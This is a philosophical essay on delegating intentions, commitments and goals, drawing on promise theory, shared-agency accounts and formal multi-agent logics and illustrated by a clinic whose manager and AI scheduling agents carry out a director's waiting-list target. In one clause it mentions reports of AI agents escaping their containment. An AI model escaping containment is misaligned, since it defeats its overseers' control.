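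The theory leaves room for the other two kinds of inheritance. It expressly allows an agent to promise to follow another's orders, which is a promise to track them. The contents of two agents' intentions can also coincide, though nobody should count on it. If the clinic wanted as much assurance as possible, every party in the chain would have to promise every other party to play its part. The director, the manager and the two AI agents form six pairs, and there would be ten if the second agent brought in one more delegate. Burgess notes that the effort required grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, and that in practice people often decide to trust one another instead.

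### Where Burgess lets intent pass

Two of Burgess's own qualifications weaken the claim that intent always comes from within. The first is in a footnote, where Burgess writes that an elementary machine's intent is "simply a proxy for some human's intent". A door handle, for example, opens doors because somebody designed it to. He adds that this way of speaking soon becomes awkward, because the handle goes on working long after its inventor has died, so it is easier to treat the promise as the handle's own. That is only a reason of convenience, and the handle's purpose still comes from its inventor.

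The other qualification concerns programs. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written after reports of AI agents escaping their containment, Burgess (2026) says that programmable processes ultimately get their intended behaviour from their owner. He describes a creator's intent as having been "transferred to a mere functional representation". The transfer is usually incomplete, since a program's behaviour also depends on conditions that its owner may not have foreseen. But if the manager's rule about booking the longest-waiting patients first is part of the scheduling agent's program, then on this account the agent gets its intended behaviour from him.

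Burgess thinks that this stops being a useful description as agents become more complex. The AI agents he considers consist of a coordinating program, a language model that recommends what to do next, and various software tools, each of which may belong to a different company. Because the coordinating program can reject the model's recommendations, he holds it responsible for whatever it acts on, and holds its owner ultimately responsible for the agent. With so many contributors, tracing each intention back to a person may be impractical. He suggests that at some point it is easier to call the agent a new individual, in the way that a composition is a work in its own right. He doesn't say where that point lies, and ease of description seems a poor guide to whether an intention came from somebody else.

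Bergstra and Burgess make a further exception in the 2019 book. They say that if a superior absorbs a subordinate into a larger agent, it can promise whatever it likes on the subordinate's behalf, because outsiders no longer deal with the subordinate as an autonomous party. They also say that we may draw an agent's boundary wherever we please, so a car can be one agent or a collection of parts. Together, these two claims greatly weaken the basic principle. The clinic can promise that patients will get their messages if we count it and its software as one agent, but not if we count the messaging agent separately. The software is the same in both cases, so the principle alone can't show whether the messaging agent's intent is its own.

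### Intent as a behavioural bias

Burgess's *Quantitative Promise Theory* defines intent as a "persistent and coherent behavioural bias" that appears as a stable probability distribution over a long run of observations. An outsider could in principle measure intent defined this way, and it seems that one could also copy it.

Suppose the scheduling agent offers an open evening appointment to the longest-waiting patient 95% of the time. The clinic opens a second branch with a similar list of patients and installs an exact copy of the agent there. The copy will presumably show the same 95% bias. By Burgess's definition, the copy then has an intent with the same content as the original's, and this is because somebody copied the original. The same could happen between a person and a program, if engineers trained the agent on years of the manager's bookings until it chose as he would.

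Burgess could reply that the copy is a separate agent and that its bias now operates from inside it. He makes a similar point about people in the paper on legal responsibility, where he remarks that a human clone would be an autonomous agent and not the responsibility of the original. This is a fair defence of the view that the two agents don't share one state, but it doesn't affect the match in content, which is all that copying was supposed to produce. Copying doesn't produce tracking either, because an agent trained on the manager's old bookings would keep making the same kinds of bookings if his priorities changed.

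The definition has its own problems as an account of intention. A programming error that made the agent favour patients whose surnames begin with A would be a persistent and coherent bias, but neither the manager nor the programmer intended it, and it would be odd to say that the agent did. The definition also fits one-off decisions badly. When the director relaxes the target from 400 to 420, there is no long run of similar decisions from which to estimate a distribution. Burgess's definition in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* handles this case better because it treats intent as the selection of one course of action from several, which is closer to Bratman's idea of settling a question.

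Burgess remarks, when discussing how to infer intent from behaviour, that any two strategies with the same outcome have equivalent intent. A delegate's intent could then match its principal's very easily, because differences between their plans would not count. A manager who cut the list to 400 by holding evening sessions would have the same intent as one who did it by deleting every patient who failed to answer a message, unless the description of the outcome included what happened to the patients.

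## The view that one person can act directly on another's intention

Most arguments that intent can't be delegated depend on the assumption that a delegate has to make up his own mind before acting on a principal's wishes. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, rejects this assumption, which he calls individualism. He defines it as the claim that one person can act on another's intention only by "re-issuing" it, that is, by deciding the matter afresh. Roth thinks people often act on somebody else's intention without making a fresh decision, and he calls this practical intimacy.

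### Decisions that stay made

Roth begins with one person acting alone. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to go for a bike ride on Friday. If she intends to ride when Friday comes, she may simply be carrying out Monday's decision, or she may have reopened the question and decided again to ride. Roth argues that the first must be possible. If the woman always had to decide again on Friday, she would have settled nothing on Monday, and people could never control their later actions by planning them.

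Someone who acts on an earlier decision also acts for the reasons behind it. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, imagines someone who decides to move a sofa to clear a path for a fridge. While pushing the sofa, he thinks only about getting it across the room. But he is still moving it to make way for the fridge, and if the fridge won't fit through the gap, he hasn't moved the sofa properly. Roth says he is entitled to his earlier reasons, meaning that he can act for them and rely on the conclusion he drew from them without going through them again.

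Roth thinks the same can happen between two people. One friend lets another choose where they will have dinner because it is her birthday. She decides on an Indian restaurant, and they go there. He is acting on his own decision to let her choose, but Roth argues that this can't fully explain why he goes. If he still had to decide whether to go to the Indian restaurant, she would only have made a suggestion. Since she did get to choose, her decision must settle the matter for him in the way his own earlier decisions do.

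She only has to tell him what she has decided, just as the cyclist only has to remember on Friday what she decided on Monday. He then has an ordinary intention, because he treats the restaurant as settled and makes other plans around it. But he got it in an unusual way, without weighing the options. If anyone asks for his reasons, he may soon have to refer them to her, and she can correct him if he sets off for the wrong place.

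Roth extends the point about reasons with a driving example. A driver in an unfamiliar city is trying to get to a conference, and his passenger, who has studied the route, tells him to turn left. She wants him to get onto a road called Dunedin, which leads to High Street and then downtown. The driver knows none of this. Roth nevertheless says that the driver turns left in order to get onto Dunedin, because the driver is entitled to her reasons.

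One might object that the driver turns left only to comply with the passenger's instruction, which he expects to get him to the conference. Roth replies that it would take something like elite military training to make someone think that narrowly. A normal driver considers the purpose of the instruction, so he asks questions if they seem to be heading east when downtown is to the south. But these questions don't show that he has taken over the passenger's reasons. He too wants to reach the conference, and anyone who followed directions only as a way to get there would also speak up when they seemed wrong.

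### Entitlement, authority and testimony

The hearer is entitled to rely on the speaker's conclusion about what to do without checking how the speaker reached it. This entitlement comes with the speaker's authority to settle what the hearer will do on some matter. Roth distinguishes this from political or moral authority. A person has the same kind of authority over her own future actions whenever she makes a plan.

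Roth compares this with accepting what other people say. Someone who asks a stranger for the time normally just believes the answer, rather than merely considering it while looking for evidence. Roth infers that communication can pass on a belief itself as well as its content. He takes the model from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compares testimony with the kind of memory that preserves a belief along with its justification. Roth argues that if a stranger's answer can pass on a belief, a command can pass on an intention. Burge also holds that people are generally entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt. Roth takes no position on whether they have a similar general entitlement to others' intentions.

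His caution seems right, because the comparison fails in an important way. The time is the same for the stranger and the person who asked, but a decision that makes sense for a clinic director facing an inspection may not make sense for the manager who will have to give up his evenings. For him to rely on her decision, she must have given some weight to his interests, as well as being competent and honest. Roth (2014) accepts a condition of this kind, saying that a person who ignores another's interests when deciding for both of them loses the authority to settle what the other does.

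Roth doubts that consent, the obvious source of the authority, can explain every case. A stranger at the scene of an accident may tell a bystander to call an ambulance before he has had any chance to grant her authority. If he grants it after hearing the instruction, he is really deciding whether to follow it. Consent also doesn't explain the entitlement, because allowing someone to tell you what to do doesn't make her conclusions sound. You would still need grounds for thinking her competent.

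Roth suggests instead that people may have some of this authority over one another simply because they are social, just as they have it over their own later actions because they plan. In the 2014 paper he argues that if the driver is entitled to the passenger's reasons for turning left, she must have been in a position to settle that he would do so. But Roth bases the entitlement on the claim that the driver acts for the passenger's reasons, which an individualist denies. Roth says that he hasn't given a complete defence of the authority.

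The puzzle about how anyone can settle what another person will do is less of a problem for delegation than for friends going out to dinner. Velleman, who raised it, grants that a boss or a commanding officer can decide what subordinates will do. He objects only that this isn't a way of sharing an intention as equals, and a director and a manager don't need to be equals for her to delegate to him.

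Roth also uses the idea to explain what the two parties owe each other. If the manager takes up the director's intention and then drops it for no good reason, he lets her down, much as he would let himself down by dropping a plan of his own. She has a commitment to him as well. If she told him to shorten the list and then cancelled the overtime budget, she would undermine a conclusion she had led him to rely on. These commitments depend on an intention passing from her to him, whereas Singh's social commitments can hold regardless of what anyone intends.

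### Directives that pass on intentions

Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, develops Roth's idea into a general account of directives, the commands, requests and cues by which one person gets another to do something. "Can you pass the salt?" counts as a directive if both people take it for granted that the hearer will pass it.

In Story's opening example, a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in the office they share. He doesn't know where it is, so she tells him to check the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, and finally her desk, where he finds it. She asks him to scan and email it to her, which he does after hanging up. He acted on her deliberation rather than his own. Story concludes that the search expressed her agency as well as his, and that there is no sharp line between what she was doing and what he was doing.

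On his account, a directive normally communicates the speaker's intention for the hearer, who adopts it without deliberating independently about what to do. Most philosophers who write about directives think instead that they give the hearer a reason. In Joseph Raz's version, the most influential, an authoritative directive typically gives the hearer a reason to do what it prescribes and an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain other considerations, such as those the speaker has already taken into account. The hearer then has less to weigh but still has to decide what to do.

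Story's main argument against this view is that people use directives to save the hearer from having to decide. If the colleague had only advised him that the filing cabinet was a good bet, he would have had to combine her advice with everything else he knew about the office. Story also appeals to how speakers think. The owner of a lawn-mowing firm who has one lawn to mow nearby and another out of town asks herself which one her employees will mow tomorrow, not how to give them a reason to mow it.

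Story also argues from responsibility. If a chief executive orders her press officer to announce, falsely, that profits are rising, Story thinks the announcement is hers as well as the press officer's, even if she dies before he makes it. Story thinks this would be hard to explain if she had only given the press officer a reason.

Raz's defenders can answer all of these arguments. People often respond to reasons without stopping to think, and Story himself describes baseball outfielders who start running towards a fly ball before they could have deliberated. Responding in that way takes almost no time, so a directive could work by giving a reason and still save time. The lawn-mowing owner can ignore the question of how to motivate her employees because she already pays them. As for the press officer, someone who bribes a witness to lie only gives him a reason, yet we hold the briber responsible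 for the lie. Story's account fits the phone search well, but so does the view that he had an excellent reason to look wherever his colleague told him to.

The two accounts would be closer if intentions could create reasons. Many philosophers deny that they can, citing the "bootstrapping objection" that nobody can acquire a reason to do something foolish merely by deciding to do it. In *One Dogma of Philosophy of Action*, Matthew Noah Smith (2016) urges them to stop treating this objection as a central insight. If an intention could both settle what its holder will do and give him a reason to do it, a directive that passed on the intention might do both for the hearer.

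### Two heads, two intentions

After the phone call there is one intention in the colleague's head and another in Story's, which may suggest that nothing has passed between them. Story mentions the possibility of a single intention spanning two minds, but he adopts the less exotic view that there are two intentions with the same content and force, both originating in the colleague's deliberation. He suspects that the choice between these descriptions is largely a matter of terminology.

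This involves more than two people intending the same thing, though it isn't inheritance in the most literal sense. The receptionist who overheard the clinic's target also intends what the director intends, but she made that decision herself. If Story is right, the manager can intend something he never decided on.

The comparison with memory makes this view less strange. We would say the cyclist has the same intention on Friday as on Monday, even though her brain has changed, because she still has the commitment and can still rely on the thinking behind it. But her memory preserves the decision in a mind that also contains her values and most of what she knew when she made it. A manager may receive the director's target without the director's values or knowledge, which makes it harder to see his intention as a continuation of the director's.

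Berent Enç suggests that a mental state counts as an intention only if it results from the deliberation of the person who has it. Story replies with the case of Eumaeus, who believes that his king, Odysseus, can decide what Eumaeus will do. When Odysseus tells him to bring a bow, Eumaeus regards the question of whether to bring it as closed, so it makes no sense for him to deliberate about it. But to regard a question about one's own action as closed is more or less to have an intention, so Eumaeus can have one without deliberating.

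The weak point is the word "can". Eumaeus might believe that a king has the right to decide and still wonder whether to obey. To believe that the question is closed, he must also take it for granted that he will do as he is told. Individualists will say that taking this for granted is a standing decision of his own. Story can answer that Eumaeus may never have made such a decision and may just have grown used to obeying. Roth adds that even if the relationship began with a decision, this wouldn't show that the king's authority is really Eumaeus's own in another form. Someone could become an altruist for selfish reasons and still be genuinely altruistic.

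### Refusing and reconsidering

Burgess gives the receiving agent the final say because a hearer can always refuse. But people can also drop their own plans without having to decide everything again at the last moment.

Roth and Story both describe what would reopen the question. The friends would think again if the Indian restaurant had closed for a private party, or if the friend who chose it had missed important considerations because of a bias. An employee delivering a package should stop to help someone who urgently needs it. No employee would treat an order to jump off a cliff as settling what to do, because his employer has no authority over such matters. In each case the hearer is ready to reconsider if something comes up, but that doesn't mean he reconsiders every time.

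This answers the objection for routine instructions but works less well near the limits of the speaker's authority. Story says that a hearer can ask whether the speaker is entitled to direct him without asking whether the action is a good idea. But if the director told the manager to work every Saturday until March, the manager could hardly judge whether she was entitled to without considering how reasonable the demand was. He would then be doing much of the deliberation that the directive was supposed to save him.

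Story also argues that the action still belongs to the hearer because he remains ready to reconsider. While carrying out someone else's decision, he watches for changes that would make it a mistake, and Story considers this as much a sign of agency as deciding is. On this account, Ellerman's hired accomplice could act directly on his employer's intention to rob the bank and still be guilty, because he knew what he was doing and could have stopped.

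### Autonomy

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argues in *In Defense of Anarchism* that responsible people must act on their own judgement, and that anyone who does something only because they were told to gives up their autonomy. If Story is right, people give up their autonomy in this way all the time.

Story replies that someone can freely choose to be directed. A soldier whose commander orders him to storm a beach hasn't judged for himself whether to storm it, but if he decided to become a soldier, obeying reasonable orders is part of the life he chose. Story first proposes that obedience is autonomous if the person freely chose the course of action he is carrying out, could have foreseen that it would involve directives of this kind, and can withdraw. This excludes a soldier who was brainwashed, even voluntarily. Story admits that it also wrongly excludes someone who holds a lift door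 for a stranger, so he adds that it may be enough if the person would have endorsed being disposed to comply, had he thought about it beforehand.

That addition is too permissive. Story discusses Thomas Hill's example of a "deferential wife", who happily serves her husband and tends not to form interests or values of her own. She might well endorse her deference if asked. Story agrees that something has gone badly wrong, because she spends her whole life carrying out her husband's plans. So it must matter how much of her life she hands over, as well as whether she would approve of doing so. The manager hands over much less, since the director decides only some of what he does at work. How it feels to carry out someone else's decision is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in experiments on following orders.

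Roth argues that relying on settled decisions is a condition of autonomy. A person who could never trust her earlier plans would have to do all her thinking at the moment of action, and would govern her life badly. The argument is convincing for a person's own plans. When the plans are someone else's, Roth adds that the hearer's entitlement lapses if he could not come to understand the reasons behind them or would never endorse them.

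Roth is stricter than Story on this point. Story says that a child told to look both ways before crossing the road does it for his own safety, even if he doesn't understand that. On Roth's condition, a child too young to grasp the explanation would not be acting for that reason. The condition gives the hearer some protection against being used for purposes he would reject. It also means that a delegate who couldn't understand why he had been given a task could not take over the principal's reasons for it, however faithfully he did the work.

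### Where the director's decision runs out

When the director gives the manager his target, she settles whether to shorten the list, by how much and by when. If he simply sets to work, he is acting directly on her intention in Roth's sense. If he first considers whether 400 is a sensible target and concludes that it is, he has re-issued her intention and is acting on his own intention, though the rosters might look the same in both cases.

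She said nothing about evening sessions. Story allows that a speaker's intention may be very general, leaving the hearer to work out the means. The manager has to choose between evenings and Saturdays, so most of the plan is his own. Story's phone search is nearly the opposite case, because his colleague chose each place to look. How much of an intention a delegate can act on directly depends on how much the principal has decided and communicated.

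The director's unstated reasons still matter on Roth's account. Suppose the inspectors will judge the clinic on its list as it stood in mid-February, and the manager reaches 400 on the last day of the month. He has done what she asked, but too late for the inspection, which was her reason for asking, so by that standard he has failed. Roth's conditions don't exclude this reason, because he could have understood and endorsed it if she had explained it. But it would be unfair to blame him for missing a deadline nobody mentioned. A delegate's work can therefore fail by the principal's standard without the delegate being at fault.

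In the earlier version of the story, two doctors resigned in January and the manager quietly gave up on the target. Roth accepts that new circumstances can defeat an intention, particularly when the person who formed it isn't available to revise it. But the director is available, so while the manager has good reason to reopen the question, he should do it with her. If she relaxes the target to 420, he can take up the new figure as directly as he took up the old one, but only once she tells him, because on Roth's account an intention has to be communicated before anyone else can act on it.

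The director might also have given the same target to the head nurse. Story points out that Roth explains what each would owe the director but not what they would owe each other, and suggests that each can hold the other to the plan, partly because both are carrying out the same person's decision. This seems plausible if they know they are working together. If the director had spoken to each separately, they might both act on her intention and still book the same consulting room for the same evening.

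## The view that delegates adopt goals while commitments change hands

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people act in a shared setting, needed an account of delegation that they could build into software. Many of them divide delegation into two events. The delegate adopts the principal's goal, meaning that it forms its own goal because the principal has one. Separately, one party becomes committed to another to produce a result. On this account, no mental state passes between the two parties, but the delegate's goal can still depend on the principal's.

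### A goal with an escape clause

The best-known formal account of settled goals is by Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, who wanted to specify how an artificial agent should balance its beliefs, goals and actions. Their central idea is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out as follows for an agent $x$ and a result $p$:

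$$\begin{aligned}\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv\ & \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}(p)) \wedge \text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\ \wedge\\ & \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}(p))\big)\end{aligned}$$

Let $x$ be the clinic manager and $p$ the statement that the waiting list is 400. He has the goal that the list will be 400 later, believes that it isn't 400 now, and won't drop the goal until he believes either that the list has reached 400 or that it never will ($\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ is false from now on). An intention is a persistent goal of doing an action while believing that one is about to do it, which excludes doing it by accident.

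A delegate with only this sort of goal would be too stubborn. If the director cancelled the target, the manager would have to carry on, because he could still shorten the list. Cohen and Levesque, in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, therefore add a third term, $q$, which they call an "escape clause". An agent with the goal $\text{P-GOAL}(x,p,q)$ may also drop it on coming to believe that $q$ is false, so at least one of these must be true before it gives up:

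$$\text{BEL}(x,p)\ \vee\ \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\ \vee\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg q)$$

They use the escape clause to explain requests. A speaker who makes a request wants the hearer to intend the result on condition that the speaker still wants it and the hearer is disposed to help. If the director asks the manager for a list of 400, the manager's $q$ is that she wants the list cut and that he is disposed to help her. The goal is his own, but he is free to drop it if he thinks she has changed her mind.

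The manager's goal does not fully track the director's, for two reasons. His goal depends on what he believes about her, so it doesn't change if she changes her mind and keeps that to herself. The formula also permits him to give up the goal under certain conditions but doesn't require him to, so a manager who had grown fond of the target could pursue it long after she had dropped it and still satisfy the definition. Making his goal follow hers would require a further rule that agents abandon a goal once their reason for it has gone.

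Creel also tries to repair other faults that Singh found in the theory. Under the theory, an agent can't intend to repeat something it has just done, because a persistent goal has to be something the agent believes to be false, and it is already true that the agent has just done it. The clinic's second AI agent therefore couldn't intend to send a patient the same message twice in a row. Creel lets agents intend an action for its expected outcome, so the agent can send the second message to get the reply that the first one didn't. Singh also showed that an agent can't have several intentions at once if it doesn't know which it will finish first. That would stop the manager from intending both to run evening sessions and to check the list. Creel therefore allows weaker intentions that don't yet include a settled plan. These are problems with the definition of intention, and the escape clause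 would work equally well with a better definition.

### Three ways of relying on somebody

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, treat delegating a goal and adopting it as complementary attitudes that link agents who work together. In their theory, an agent delegates when its plan relies on something another agent will do, even if the other agent doesn't know about the plan.

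In weak delegation, the principal takes advantage of what somebody else will do anyway. If a neighbouring hospital is about to open a clinic that will take 40 of the director's patients, she can include that in her forecast without telling anyone. In mild delegation, the principal brings about the behaviour she wants without an agreement. The director might publish every department's waiting times, expecting the managers to shorten their lists to avoid embarrassment. Strong delegation involves a request or an order that the delegate understands and accepts, as when she asks the manager for a list of 400 and he agrees.

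In Castelfranchi's sense, the manager adopts the director's goal if he comes to want the list cut so that she gets what she wants, and for as long as he believes she wants it. Cohen and Levesque's formula leaves that second condition optional. The manager of another clinic who copied the figure of 400 because it seemed sensible would have the same goal, but he would be imitating her, and he would have no reason to stop if she changed her mind.

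Castelfranchi distinguishes between adopting another person's goal out of benevolence, as part of an exchange, and to cooperate towards a result both parties need. The reason affects how closely the delegate follows the principal. A manager working only for his salary will stop when the director tells him to. One who wants a short waiting list for the patients' sake may continue without her, because he had his own reason from the start.

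A delegate can also restrict or expand the task it receives, as Falcone (2000) observes in *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption*. *Redefining User Expectations*, a study of robots with adjustable autonomy, uses a classification of help from the same theory. In the table, the manager has told the scheduling agent to fill Tuesday's session with the longest-waiting patients.

| Kind of help | What the delegate does | At the clinic |
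|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the principal asked | Fills Tuesday's session in order of waiting time |
| Sub-help | Only part of it | Fills half of the session |
| Over-help | What the principal asked, and more | Fills Thursday's session as well |
| Critical help | Gets the result by a different plan | Fills Tuesday's session with patients who live nearby and are likelier to come |
| Critical sub-help | Changes the plan and delivers part of the result | Fills half of Tuesday's session with patients who live nearby |
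| Critical over-help | Changes the plan and does more | Fills both sessions with patients who live nearby |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves another of the principal's interests instead | Leaves Tuesday's session empty because no nurse is on duty |

The last row is the most awkward for anyone who judges a delegate by whether its goal matches the principal's instruction. The scheduling agent neither follows the plan nor produces the result, but it may be doing what the manager would have wanted. Falcone calls disagreements "collaborative conflicts" when they arise because a delegate is trying to help the client better or more deeply. Whether the extra help is welcome depends on how well the delegate knows the client's interests. A manager who knew about the mid-February inspection could have helped the director by finishing early, but one who guessed the date wrong might have spent the overtime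 budget too soon.

### The principal's side

*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007) describes what a principal has to want and believe to delegate. It begins with a flaw in Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention. A man might want to go to a shoe shop on Saturday and also have the persistent goal that it will be sunny all weekend. If he goes to the shop and the sun is shining afterwards in every future he prefers, the definition implies that he intends the weekend to be sunny, even though going to the shop doesn't affect the weather.

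Lorini and colleagues correct this by requiring a belief that the result depends on the agent:

$$\text{Int}_i\,\varphi = \text{Pref}_i F\varphi\ \wedge\ \neg\text{Bel}_i\,\varphi\ \wedge\ \text{Bel}_i\neg\text{Stit}_{AGT\setminus\{i\}}F\varphi$$

In stit ("sees to it that") logic, agent $i$ intends $\varphi$ if it wants $\varphi$ to be true eventually ($F\varphi$), doesn't believe that $\varphi$ is already true, and believes that the choices of all the other agents ($AGT\setminus\{i\}$) won't secure $\varphi$ without its own. For example, a man can't intend for the sun to shine if he believes that the weather doesn't depend on him.

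They then define two kinds of delegation. In both, the principal wants a particular delegate to bring about the result and doesn't believe it has already happened. The principal delegates passively if she thinks the delegate may bring it about whatever she does now. She delegates actively if she believes the delegate won't bring it about unless she intervenes, and doesn't believe it will happen regardless of what the delegate does.

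Lorini and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of delegation. A principal who delegates passively intends neither the result nor that the delegate bring it about, so the director who relies on the neighbouring hospital doesn't intend it to take her patients. A principal who delegates actively does intend that the delegate see to the result ($\text{Int}_i\,\text{Stit}_j\,\varphi$). This follows because active delegation includes all three parts of an intention. The director wants the manager to cut the list, she believes that he won't do it without her intervention, and she doesn't believe that he has already cut it to 400, since she doesn't believe it has reached 400.

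The theorem conflicts with the own-action condition because, on this definition, the director can intend the manager's action if she believes he needs her to prompt him. A defender of the condition would reply that wanting something and believing one has a part to play don't settle what another person will do. Lorini and colleagues have changed what "intend" requires, so they haven't refuted the condition as its defenders understand it.

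Their definitions also don't require the delegate to want or believe anything. The director could delegate actively before speaking to the manager, because she need only be convinced that she must do something to get him to act.

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, argue that a principal must communicate with a delegate in order to delegate. They distinguish delegation by request, which the delegate can refuse, from delegation by order. A car owner who delegates a repair by request relies on the mechanic to do it, tells him so, and gives him permission to work on the car. The owner must have the power to give that permission, and the mechanic must not already have it. A company president who sends an employee to a press meeting delegates by order, which imposes an obligation instead. The requirement that the delegate lack permission beforehand seems too strict for requests.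 If a manager could already open evening sessions on his own initiative, a director who asked him to open them wouldn't be delegating by this definition, although most people would say she was.

Longin and Nguyen contrast their account with that of Timothy Norman and Chris Reed, who analyse how an imperative creates an obligation for the hearer to carry out a task. Longin and Nguyen think it too simple to reduce delegation to an obligation. But Norman and Reed also distinguish responsibility for performing an action from responsibility for achieving a result, which helps in deciding who answers for what. If the second AI agent's task is only to message patients, it has done its job once it sends the messages, but if its task is to obtain replies, it hasn't done its job until patients reply. A principal who delegates only an action remains responsible for the result.

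### What moves when a debtor delegates

The other half of the account comes from Singh's work on social commitments. He writes a commitment as $C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result})$, which means that the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. Suppose the director has told the board that if it funds the extra staff, she will get the list down to 400. Her commitment is $C(\text{director}, \text{board}, \text{funding}, 400)$, and either party can change it.

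| Operation | Who performs it | What happens to the director's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | The debtor | It becomes $C(\text{manager}, \text{board}, \text{funding}, 400)$ |
| Assign | The creditor | It becomes $C(\text{director}, \text{health authority}, \text{funding}, 400)$ |
| Cancel | The debtor | It ends without the result, and she may owe something else in its place |
| Release | The creditor | It ends, and she no longer owes the result |

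When the director delegates, the debtor changes, but the creditor (the board), the condition and the result stay the same. The notation has no term for the inspection, the evening sessions or anybody's determination to succeed, so none of these can move with the commitment, just as none could move with a burden token.

Under this definition, the director no longer owes the board anything once she has delegated. That may suit her, but the board trusted her and may know nothing about the manager. A system designer who wants her to remain liable needs an extra rule. The designer could keep her commitment alongside the manager's, so that the board can hold either of them to the target, or give her a fallback commitment, $C(\text{director}, \text{board}, \text{manager fails}, 400)$, under which she has to act only if he doesn't deliver.

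Because the clinic's manager answers to the director and not to the board, the director has kept her own commitment and obtained a new one from the manager, $C(\text{manager}, \text{director}, \text{overtime pay}, 400)$. This isn't delegation in Singh's sense. Where delegation works like this, the number of commitments grows as a task passes down a chain, but none changes hands.

Longin and Nguyen object to starting from commitments because they think observable social facts only express publicly what goes on inside agents. Singh's overbooked airline is a good counterexample, since it has commitments without matching goals for them to express.

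### Intending to and intending that

Neither adopting a goal nor owing a result explains why a principal should keep helping with a task after delegating it. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus address this in their theory of SharedPlans, which describes how agents can work together before anyone has a complete plan. They distinguish intending to do something from intending that something happen.

An agent that intends to do something has to find a way to do it and then act. If it intends that something happen, it may have no action of its own in mind, but it should avoid plans that would get in the way and look for ways to help if the result is in danger. The manager intends to hold evening sessions, while the director intends that he hold them. So she shouldn't cancel his overtime budget, and if she hears that two doctors are about to resign, she should tell him.

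This is the best case for saying that a principal and a delegate partly share a plan. Grosz and Kraus allow a principal to contract out a task without knowing how the other agent will do it, as long as she believes it can. The director and the manager can agree on the target, the deadline and the protection of urgent cases, and can both know that the manager is responsible for the method, while leaving the rosters to him. The second AI agent isn't part of this arrangement because it doesn't know there is a target.

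*On Acting Together* (1990), from Cohen and Levesque's research programme, defines what it means for a team to be jointly committed to a goal. Its members have to know and care about how the whole effort is going, which often requires them to communicate. A member who privately concludes that the goal is out of reach should make sure the others find out. By that standard, the manager let the director down in January, when he gave up on the target without telling her, as well as in March, when the list was still too long.

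### When the director drops the target

The clinic case shows how much goals and commitments can differ. Let $p$ be a list of 400 by March with no urgent case delayed. The manager has the goal $\text{P-GOAL}(\text{manager}, p, q)$, where $q$ is that the director wants $p$ and he is disposed to help her. He also has the commitment $C(\text{manager}, \text{director}, \text{overtime pay}, p)$.

| Event | The manager's goal | His commitment to the director |
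|---|---|---|
| She drops the target and releases him | He may give it up | It ends |
| She drops the target but tells nobody | He still has it | It continues |
| He hears a false rumour that she has dropped it | He may give it up | It continues |
| Two doctors resign and he decides that 400 is impossible | He may give it up | It continues until she releases him or he cancels it |
| She releases him but says she still hopes for 400 | He still has it | It ends |

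In the middle three rows, the manager's goal depends on what he believes, whereas his commitment depends on what he and the director have done. The director can therefore rely more on the commitment, since a misunderstanding doesn't release him from it. But if she forgets to release him, he can owe her a result that neither of them wants any longer.

If the director drops the target, she is still committed to the board. She can release the manager from his commitment because she is his creditor, but only the board can release her from hers. If it refuses, she must either cancel her commitment and accept the consequences or pursue a target she no longer believes in.

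The director's change of mind may also fail to reach the AI agents. If the scheduling agent has an adopted goal at all, its escape clause refers to what the manager wants, not what the director wants. The manager may still want full sessions because he has already paid for the staff, in which case the agent should keep booking patients. Every delegate in a chain follows the party directly above it, so a change at the top stops wherever someone forgets to pass it on or has another reason to continue.

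Relaxing the target from 400 to 420 takes more steps than dropping it. The director releases the manager from his old commitment and obtains a new one for 420. The escape clause lets him give up his old goal, because she no longer wants a list of 400, but he has to adopt the goal of 420 separately.

### Adoption by definition

The main objection to this account is that it assumes the very thing a theory of delegation should explain. Cohen and Levesque, in *Speech Acts and Rationality*, an earlier paper from 1985, prove that if a speaker tells a helpful hearer to do something, the hearer will eventually do it. Their definition of a helpful agent $x$ is roughly this:

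$$\begin{aligned}\text{HELPFUL}(x,y) \equiv \forall a\,\big[&\text{BEL}(x,\text{GOAL}(y,\Diamond\text{DONE}(x,a))) \wedge \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\neg\text{DONE}(x,a))\\ &\rightarrow \text{P-GOAL}(x,\text{DONE}(x,a))\big]\end{aligned}$$

In words, if $x$ believes that $y$ wants it to do something eventually, and $x$ has no conflicting goal of its own, then $x$ has a persistent goal of doing it. In the clinic, the director tells the manager to open evening sessions. The manager takes her to be sincere, so he believes she wants him to open them. Because he is helpful, he now has a persistent goal of opening them. Cohen and Levesque also assume that he is competent to perform his own actions, will get an opportunity and won't find the task impossible, and from this they prove that he eventually opens the sessions. The manager acquires the director's goal in a single step, by the definition of "helpful".

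Cohen and Levesque admit that their principles of cooperation are simplistic and that more refined versions would be desirable. The definition makes helpful agents far too accommodating. If the manager believed that the director would like him to work every Saturday, and he had no goal of avoiding it, he would adopt that as a goal even if she had never asked. Employees usually distinguish between what their boss would like and what she has told them to do. The definition also doesn't let an agent drop a goal when the request is withdrawn, so a helpful manager would have to carry on with a task after the director called it off. The 1990 version fixes this, but it still makes helpfulness a condition of the hearer's intention without explaining what makes someone helpful.

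Castelfranchi's reasons for adoption help explain why a manager might take up the director's goal, but not when a reason is strong enough. The clinic manager, for example, gave up on the target while he was still drawing his salary.

The formula also can't settle Roth and Story's dispute with individualists, because it fits both a manager who re-issues the director's intention and one who acts on it directly.

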